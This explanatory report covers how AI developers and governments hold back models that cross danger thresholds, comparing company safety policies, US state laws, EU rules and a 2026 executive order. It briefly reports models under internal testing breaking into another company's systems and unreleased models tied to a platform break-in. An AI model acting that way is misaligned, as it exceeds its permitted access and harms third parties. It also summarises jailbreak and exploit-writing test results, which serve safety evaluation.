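# Holding back AI models that cross a danger threshold: full stops, restricted access and staged release

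## What choices remain when a finished model needs safeguards that do not exist yet?

A large AI model is a very big file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a company produces by training on huge amounts of data. The company then tests the model, adds protections against misuse and sells access to it. Sometimes the tests reveal an ability the company had not planned for, such as breaking into computer systems unaided or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and the company does not yet have protections that would reliably keep customers from using that ability. The company can then hold the model back, or a government can make it do so. This decision, called a deployment hold, keeps the model from outside users until certain conditions are met, whether or not anyone has published them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the makers of the strongest public models, each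 held back at least one model in 2026, and the US government intervened in the release of others.

### Thresholds, and when a crossing comes to light

Large developers tie decisions about holding back a model to a frontier safety framework, a published policy built around capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a model needs stronger protections, called required safeguards. The usual thresholds concern cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical May 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the core promise of such policies is to test for dangerous abilities, use the results to set the model's risk level, and not release a model that is too risky until the company has sufficient protections.

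In these tests, or evaluations, the developer gives the model tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity and counts the successes. For example, Anthropic had its models try to write exploits, programs that use a flaw to seize control, for since-repaired flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which gave little warning of the next model's result. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic held back in April 2026, wrote 181 working exploits on the same test, according to figures reproduced in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

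Jumps like that are a large part of why developers can discover so late that a model has crossed a threshold. Nobody can yet predict a model's abilities from its training plan. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed its tests would stay under the threshold even after much further scaling. In its running log of changes to that policy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict abilities. It relied instead on observation and rough estimates. Some of its tests also left out basic ways to elicit a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Such omissions always make a model look safer than it is, though Anthropic thought the resulting error was probably small.

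Developers test models during training, so they can discover partway through that a model has crossed a danger threshold. But testing takes time. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six because rushing had made the tests worse, and a model can change a lot in six months.

By the time a company learns that its model crosses a danger threshold, it has spent most or all of the training money. But much of the work on safeguards can start only once the model exists, because testers need it to find the gaps. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company spent several weeks attacking and hardening the protections around a June 2026 model. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it still had to develop the safeguards needed for a wide release and would try new ones first on a less dangerous model.

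Tests also do not always give a clear yes or no, so a developer may have to choose a form of release without knowing which side of the threshold its model is on. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before its September 2026 launch because the model had triggered safety protocols. It was the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical", the top level on the company's cyber ability scale, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had previewed in late June, stayed below that level because it found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and the building blocks of exploits, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI still released it in phases, partly because benchmarks cannot capture every way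 of combining a model with other tools. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was under its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the judgement was more subjective than it would have liked.

### What the developer controls, and when it loses control

Customers of the leading companies never get a copy of the model. They send requests over the internet to a model running on computers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can therefore decide who has an account and intervene before an answer reaches the user. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse prohibited requests, and it also uses safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the output for dangerous content as the model produces it. If a classifier flags the output in a higher-risk case, generation can pause while a larger model reads the whole conversation, and the user never sees an answer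 that the larger model rejects.

Records of past use help a developer spot misuse that a single request wouldn't reveal. Fifty questions about a software flaw from one account, each about a different hospital, are probably not innocent, even though any one of them might be. OpenAI reviews flagged accounts across conversations for this reason, and Anthropic by default keeps data from the use of its Mythos models for 30 days. Records also help the developer find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. The worst are universal jailbreaks, which work across a class of harmful tasks. When someone finds one, the developer can retrain the classifier on generated imitations of the attack and apply the new version to all users at once. If that fails, it can switch the model off.

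Almost all of these safeguards are lost once the weights are public. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer has no classifier, no log and no account to close. The developer also cannot recall the copies. A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but users can train it further. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that this takes little effort when they retrained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

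Even the strictest hold depends on computer security, because stealing a model's weights has the same result as publishing them. In 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls around its weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit makes copying them slow and gives the company time to notice.

### The options, from closed to open

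Suppose a developer finishes a model, Heron, and learns a week later that it can discover unknown flaws in common software and write working attacks without help. This capability crosses the developer's cyber threshold. The existing classifiers catch some of the misuse but far from all. Three people want to use Heron: an engineer who defends a hospital's network, a student taking a statistics course, and an extortionist who locks companies' files for ransom.

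| Option | What the developer does | Hospital engineer | Student | Extortionist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full hold | Admits nobody outside except testers | No access | No access | No access |
| Vetted access | Checks each applicant's identity and purpose | Can look for flaws in the hospital's systems, once approved | No access | No access, short of a false or stolen identity |
| Capability restriction | Opens Heron widely but blocks dangerous cyber tasks | Everyday help, with blocks on some legitimate security work | Normal use | Everyday help; no attacks, unless a jailbreak works |
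| Staged rollout | Widens access in planned steps and decides before each one | Probably in an early step | In a later step | Arrives with the public, and meets whatever safeguards exist by then |
| General release | Opens Heron to everyone with its ordinary safeguards | Full use | Normal use | Can attempt attacks wherever the ordinary safeguards fail |

Even under a full hold, a few outsiders use the model. The developer needs red-teamers, who test safeguards by trying to defeat them, and some of the best are not on its staff. Vetted access goes further and lets approved users do real work with the model. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, for example, gives governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services early use of advanced models so they can strengthen their defences before general release. Any limited outside use while general release is on hold counts as interim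 access.

The table orders the options by openness, but a more open option is not always more useful to each person in it. The engineer does better under vetted access, where the model will help her probe her own network, than under capability restriction, where her requests look much like the extortionist's and may be blocked too. The student does better under capability restriction than under vetted access.

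Staged rollout is a schedule, and each step has to be one of the other options. In practice, developers mix them. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported the start of GPT-6 Astra's phased release. The version on offer was limited to defensive uses, and OpenAI gradually opened the more advanced cyber functions to defenders in a programme named Daybreak. Anthropic similarly offers the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The general public gets Fable, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, while vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos.

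So the developer of Heron could begin with a full hold for testing, give the hospital engineer access a month later, and give the student a restricted version in the autumn. The engineer would keep her fuller access.

### Outside release, internal use and further training

A deployment hold restricts outsiders' access to a model, but the developer's own staff may go on using it to write code, run experiments or help train its successor. Stopping this internal deployment and stopping the training of more powerful models are separate decisions. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that people inside both companies were arguing about all three in November 2026. Some wanted to end public release of future frontier models and reserve them for internal use. Others thought the companies should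 not train new models at all.

Which of these options makes sense depends on where the danger comes from. If the worry is the extortionist, a full hold works as long as nobody steals the weights. If the worry is that the model will itself do harm while working for its developer, keeping it internal does little. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, and the year's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, supports this, since unreleased models were responsible. But a developer that stopped all internal use would also stop the testing it needs to release anything safely. A narrower rule that allows safety work and little else seems more workable when the worry is the model itself.

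In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence to its policy clarifying that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, though it is not required to. Its spokesperson said the company had accepted delays in the first phase of training for a recent model in order to improve security.

### Two precedents

OpenAI released a model in steps years before anyone had written a frontier safety framework. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and wrote unusually coherent text. It published only a version with 124 million parameters because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release,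 publishing progressively larger versions so that people could study each one before the next came out. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model in November. Four research institutions analysed the full model before its public release, an early form of vetted access.

During the nine-month hold, people surveyed by Cornell researchers rated the credibility of text from the full model at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The hold was becoming less useful because others were building similar models. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and larger models from elsewhere were public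 before November. The remaining consideration was the marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds beyond what other available models already pose. Because OpenAI published the weights at every stage, it could halt the sequence but never reverse a step. It also had not set a threshold or required safeguards beforehand, so outsiders could not use these to tell when the next step was due.

In May 2025, Anthropic had safeguards ready for Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model needed them. Its policy required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that reached certain thresholds and for any model the company could not yet place well below them. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached the thresholds. Evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons, according to a TIME report relayed in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling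 on its safety commitments*. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed the protections, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing them anyway because it expected a model in the near future to need them.

Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 to the public without a hold, with classifiers that blocked extended help with CBRN weapons. It reserved the right to relax the classifiers if later tests showed the model didn't need them. Preparing safeguards in advance is plainly better than a hold when it works, but it works only if the developer correctly guesses which dangerous ability will appear next. Anthropic had built these classifiers only for CBRN weapons, so they would have been almost useless against a model that turned out to be dangerous at hacking.

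### Holds and restrictions in 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, as Willison described.
- June: the US government briefly forces Anthropic to suspend its Mythos and Fable models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.
- 26 June: OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners whom the government had approved by name, The Next Web (2026) reported; the public follows on 9 July, according to Quartz (2026).
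- August: OpenAI pauses GPT-6 Astra, then starts the phased rollout on 3 September that Ruberry reported.
- Late September: OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, the news in Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).
- 30 September: Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon to vetted cybersecurity experts, then opens it to everyone on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced.
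- November: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and keeps Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations.

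## When do company policies and laws require a release to stop?

Laws almost never require a developer to stop a release, and company policies require it less often than they did before 2026. Most rules on dangerous models require the developer to publish a safety policy, test its models and report the results. Far fewer require it to withhold a model, and developers wrote most of those rules themselves and can change them. European Union law comes closest to requiring a stop, but it largely lets the developer define how much risk is acceptable.

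Heron, the imaginary model that can hack common software without help, is a good test case for each rule because hacking was the main worry behind the 2026 holds.

### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the last. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The promise survived several revisions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

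This duty to stop was narrower than it sounds. The formal thresholds covered CBRN weapons and the automation of AI research. Anthropic had listed hacking only as an ability to investigate further, so a developer bound by version 2.2 could have found that Heron crossed no threshold. Anthropic had also left the levels above the third largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

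Anthropic could avoid the duty in two ways. If it could not apply the full safeguards at once, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance but were quicker to set up, such as blocking certain answers or switching users to a weaker model. A footnote also allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including its own contribution, and press the US government to regulate.

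### What Anthropic changed in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, a complete rewrite. One reason it gave was that its tests had not produced clear results. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also said that the US political climate had turned against regulation, and that the higher safety levels seemed likely to require protections no company could build alone, such as the research organisation RAND's top security standard for model weights, which RAND describes as "currently not possible".

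Anthropic restructured its policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if its rivals don't. It argues that if careful developers pause, the least careful ones set the pace of development. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the separation, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

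| Capability | What Anthropic plans regardless of rivals | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its existing classifiers, checks on trusted users, red-teaming and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the model or steal it |
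| Standing in for the few experts who could develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with weights secured to about the fourth of RAND's five levels |
| Sabotage by models that have wide access to sensitive systems | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
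| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Ambitious security research, central logs of AI development, checks on Claude's behaviour, outside review of its risk report | Strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals |

None of the plans in the middle column contains an explicit promise to stop a release. The first row comes closest, because a company that promises to maintain its weapons classifiers can hardly release a new model without them.

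In most other cases, Anthropic must now explain itself when it crosses a threshold. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models. The report has to state whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the thresholds, compare its protections with the industry-wide recommendations, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk, if the company thinks they do. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed before, it must publish a separate analysis. If it concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research, it has 30 days to publish one, so its staff could be using the model for weeks before anyone outside reads about the danger.

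### Anthropic's remaining promises to delay

An appendix on competitors, already part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), still contains two firm promises to delay. One applies when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, what it calls a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. The duty ends if the company stops believing that it has a significant lead.

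Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is close to having, a highly capable model can make such an argument. It must then match or exceed their protections before going ahead. If a single rival introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to catch up, but it doesn't have to delay.

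Neither promise to delay covers the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy, in which several companies are close together in capability and at least one is careless. This is also the most likely situation. Because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all releasing models of similar strength in 2026, clear evidence that no other company is about to catch up would be hard to find. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

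A model also has to be very advanced before either promise to delay applies. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation has made AI progress at least twice as fast as normal. If developers use 3 times as much computing power in an ordinary year and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, the combined gain is 9-fold. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of progress into one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the number of researchers would not necessarily achieve this.

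In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the definition again. The company does not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere and the overall pace of progress stays constant, even if progress would have been far slower without the tools. Under this definition, Heron might not count as highly capable even if it were the best hacker in the world.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, the policy did not require it to. The company made a similar choice in November. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic had delayed its newest model because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for something so capable. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.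 Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the delay could be extended if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

So Anthropic is still willing to hold models back after dropping the general promise, but outsiders can no longer point to a rule and argue that a particular release breaks it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. The criticism seems fair. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, but few readers would have expected a revision to remove its main commitment. The company has now issued nine versions in less than three years, five of them in 2026.

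### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tied release more firmly to a model's abilities. It tracked abilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, and set two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A High model makes existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model opens new ones. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

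In the cyber category, a model is High if it removes a bottleneck that limits attacks today, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Heron would almost certainly be High. Whether it would be Critical depends on how well defended the software is.

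OpenAI committed to having safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a High model. A Critical model needs them during development too. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified sufficient safeguards for a Critical model, so it promised to halt further development until it had. This is a much stronger commitment than a promise not to deploy. But OpenAI could end the halt by specifying the safeguards itself, and the text set no minimum length. OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra, which had reached Critical, and began its phased release only about a month later.

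The framework also says OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions would at least make it difficult for OpenAI to loosen its requirements quietly, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

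Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* critical capability levels. Heron would probably reach the one for models that help attackers enough to cause severe additional harm through cyberattacks. When a model reaches a level, Google prepares a safety case, a written argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In the February 2025 version, a company governance body had to find the safety case adequate before the model could be made generally available. In September 2025 Google extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up or automate AI research.

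Google's first version, from May 2024, addressed missing safeguards more directly. If a model reached a warning threshold before the protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. This wording did not require a pause. In the February 2025 version, Google described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. All three companies have therefore made some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI was the most specific about what it would have to do before lowering its safeguards.

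### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to publish information about how they manage risk, but it doesn't set a level of danger at which they must stop a release. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards, and review both when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it.

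The law can nevertheless make a company's own stopping rule enforceable. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to follow its published framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. So if Heron's developer had promised in that framework not to release a model with Heron's abilities until its classifiers passed certain tests, releasing Heron before they passed would break the law. But the maximum penalty is only 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large, and a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that wants to stay within the law therefore has an incentive to promise little.

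Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. Whether California could enforce the promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead would depend on whether that promise is part of the framework the law requires.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the ban and replaced most of the text with provisions modelled on California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety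 incidents within 72 hours, according to the news site The Paypers in November 2026, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million.

"Unreasonable risk" is a vague standard, and developers could fairly have complained that they would learn what it meant only in court. But it is the only state rule discussed here that would have applied to a model like Heron regardless of the developer's own policy.

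Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in July 2026. An outside auditor is better placed than the public to notice that a company has released a model against its own policy, but an annual audit will usually come after the release.

### The European Union

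The EU AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The Code of Practice spells out the duty to hold back a model. Experts drew up the code for the European Commission, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused.

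A company that has signed the code has to define levels of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and decide in advance which levels it considers acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. It may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must first make them acceptable, which can mean withholding the model, restricting it, or withdrawing it from customers who already have it. After adding safeguards, it assesses the risks again.

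No American law imposes a duty like this. The duty covers development as well as release, and has no exception that lets a company go ahead because a rival already has. Its weakness is that each company decides for itself which risks are unacceptable. If Heron's developer had classed unaided attacks on common software as unacceptable without reliable classifiers, it could not release the model in Europe, but a competitor with the same model and a looser standard could.

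The Commission can challenge a threshold that allows too much risk. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and open a formal dialogue with the company. It can ask for safeguards if its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, and it can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Companies that never signed the code must reduce systemic risks in some other way, and the same powers apply to them.

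These powers are much better suited to restricting a model already on sale than to stopping one the day before launch. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release, so the company itself decides what is acceptable during the first days of access, when nobody yet knows how well the safeguards work.

### The US executive order of June 2026

President Donald Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release. It directs several agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

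The designation depends on hacking ability alone. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at cyberattacks. Heron looks like the kind of model the order was written to cover.

Under the voluntary framework, Heron's developer could ask the government during development whether the model qualified. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

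The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. The order sets no minimum period between the partners' access and general release, and does not require the developer to have any safeguards ready by then. It also does not specify what the government should do if the tests go badly. Officials could advise the developer to wait, but the process is voluntary, so the developer would not have to follow that advice.

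The order's section on frontier models explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. This disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Officials can therefore still order a developer to stop a release if they have another legal basis.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, by Morrison Foerster's calculation in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. They met the deadline, but the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later that month, DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the NSA had a key role in the testing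 programme and that its deputy director did not name the participating companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* also reported that the administration had not released the text.

The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. That description fits poorly with the order's disclaimer, but it has some support in practice. Less than four weeks after the order, OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to partners whom the government had approved by name. A company can find a formally voluntary process hard to refuse, especially if it has government contracts or expects to need government goodwill. Because the text is secret, outsiders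 cannot check how much pressure it puts on a developer.

In late September the White House added another voluntary agreement, an accord on what Trump now calls super intelligence, signed by Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that companies should monitor their models' abilities during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee ensure that problems are fixed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirement, and Mascellino described no test that a model must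 pass before release.

Amodei wants Congress to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legislation with risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators based inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also discussed slowing the field by limiting the computing power available for AI research or by blocking the training and release of new models until matching safeguards exist. Johnson reported that he prefers the second option because it rewards companies for building the safeguards. Amodei suggested that a federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause is warranted. That would give the US a legal duty to stop like the one New York removed from its bill.

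### Does access for selected users count as a release?

The answer matters most to a developer that wants to give access only to the hospital engineer from the Heron example. If her access counts as a release, the developer may need all of its safeguards in place first; otherwise, it can give her access almost immediately.

| Text | What triggers it | What the developer must do | Main exceptions | Does vetted access count? |
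|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | A threshold for CBRN weapons or AI research | Have the required safeguards before training or deploying further | Equivalent interim measures; a rival without safeguards | Yes, but with lighter requirements |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | A highly capable model and a clear lead, or careful rivals | Delay until its safety argument is strong enough, or its protections match the rivals' | Loss of the lead; a careless rival | Unclear |
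| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical ability | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: also during development | A rival's release, under conditions | Yes, but vetting can be one of the safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A critical capability level | Get approval for a safety case | May depend on what other developers do | Not clearly; the February text refers to general availability |
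| California SB 53 | A large developer and a frontier model | Publish a framework and follow it | The developer can change the framework | Yes, except for testing |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | A large developer and a frontier model | Publish a framework; report incidents | No ban left to need one | Probably as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk the signatory has judged unacceptable | Withhold, restrict or withdraw the model | The signatory sets the criteria | Usually, if the user is a customer in the EU |
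| US order of June 2026 | The NSA's designation for cyber ability | Nothing compulsory | The whole process is voluntary | It comes before general release |

Anthropic's earlier policy distinguished most clearly between public release and restricted access. From October 2024, a model that needed the third safety level had to withstand intensive red-teaming before the company offered it to the general public. Access controls and monitoring were enough for internal use, safety testing and use by sufficiently trusted outsiders. Version 3.4 of the policy no longer has such a rule. It requires reports on "publicly deployed" models but doesn't define the phrase, so Anthropic could argue either way about whether it covers a model that only a few dozen partners can use.

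OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists restricting access to trusted users as one possible safeguard against misuse. So giving the engineer access would count as a deployment, but checking her identity could help meet the safeguard requirement. Google's February 2025 framework is looser, since it requires an approved safety case only before general availability.

California's law takes the opposite approach. It counts a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving Heron to the engineer who uses it to protect her hospital would therefore count as deployment, while giving it to a red-teamer who attacks its safeguards would not. Before giving the engineer access, the developer would have to publish its report on the model, but it would not have to finish the classifiers.

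The EU's AI Act applies when a company supplies a model for use on the EU market as part of its business, even free of charge or to a single customer. Supplying a hospital in Lyon would probably count, but research and testing before the model reaches the market would not. The Code of Practice treats limiting a model to vetted users and widening access gradually as ways to reduce risk. A developer that considered Heron too dangerous for the public but acceptable for the hospital could comply with the code by giving access only to the hospital.

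## What is the case for keeping a model from everyone, and what does it cost?

A full hold is easiest to defend for a few weeks or months, while the developer works out what the model can do and finishes the safeguards. After that it becomes harder to justify, because defenders go without a useful tool and other developers catch up. In 2026 open-weight models took roughly five months to match the hacking ability of the best closed ones. A full hold also doesn't prevent harm from models running inside the company. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into another company's systems.

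### Reasons to keep everyone out

First test results can understate what a model can do. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of tests it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical on its cyber scale. It did not confirm that Astra had reached Critical until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), after experts had used the model to attack a well-defended browser and operating system. In one test, Astra found two unknown flaws and used them in a working attack. OpenAI was looking for this ability and still took 25 days to go from suspecting it to confirming it. A developer that sells a model during those weeks risks selling one that is later confirmed to have crossed the threshold.

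New safeguards are also unproven. Suppose the classifier for Heron, the imaginary hacking model, blocks 95% of an extortionist's requests. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Real attempts aren't independent, and the developer may close the account after the first few. But the developer can't know how well its defences work until skilled people have tried to break them. Holding the model back gives red-teamers time to try before criminals do.

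Weak safeguards can fail easily. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time using simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

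Some harms are also permanent. A developer can close a user's account, but it can't retrieve a working exploit or a weapon recipe that the user has already saved. A decision to wait can be reversed, because the developer can still release the model later. This difference matters most in biology, because nobody can stop a spreading pathogen in days, the way a software company can repair a flaw.

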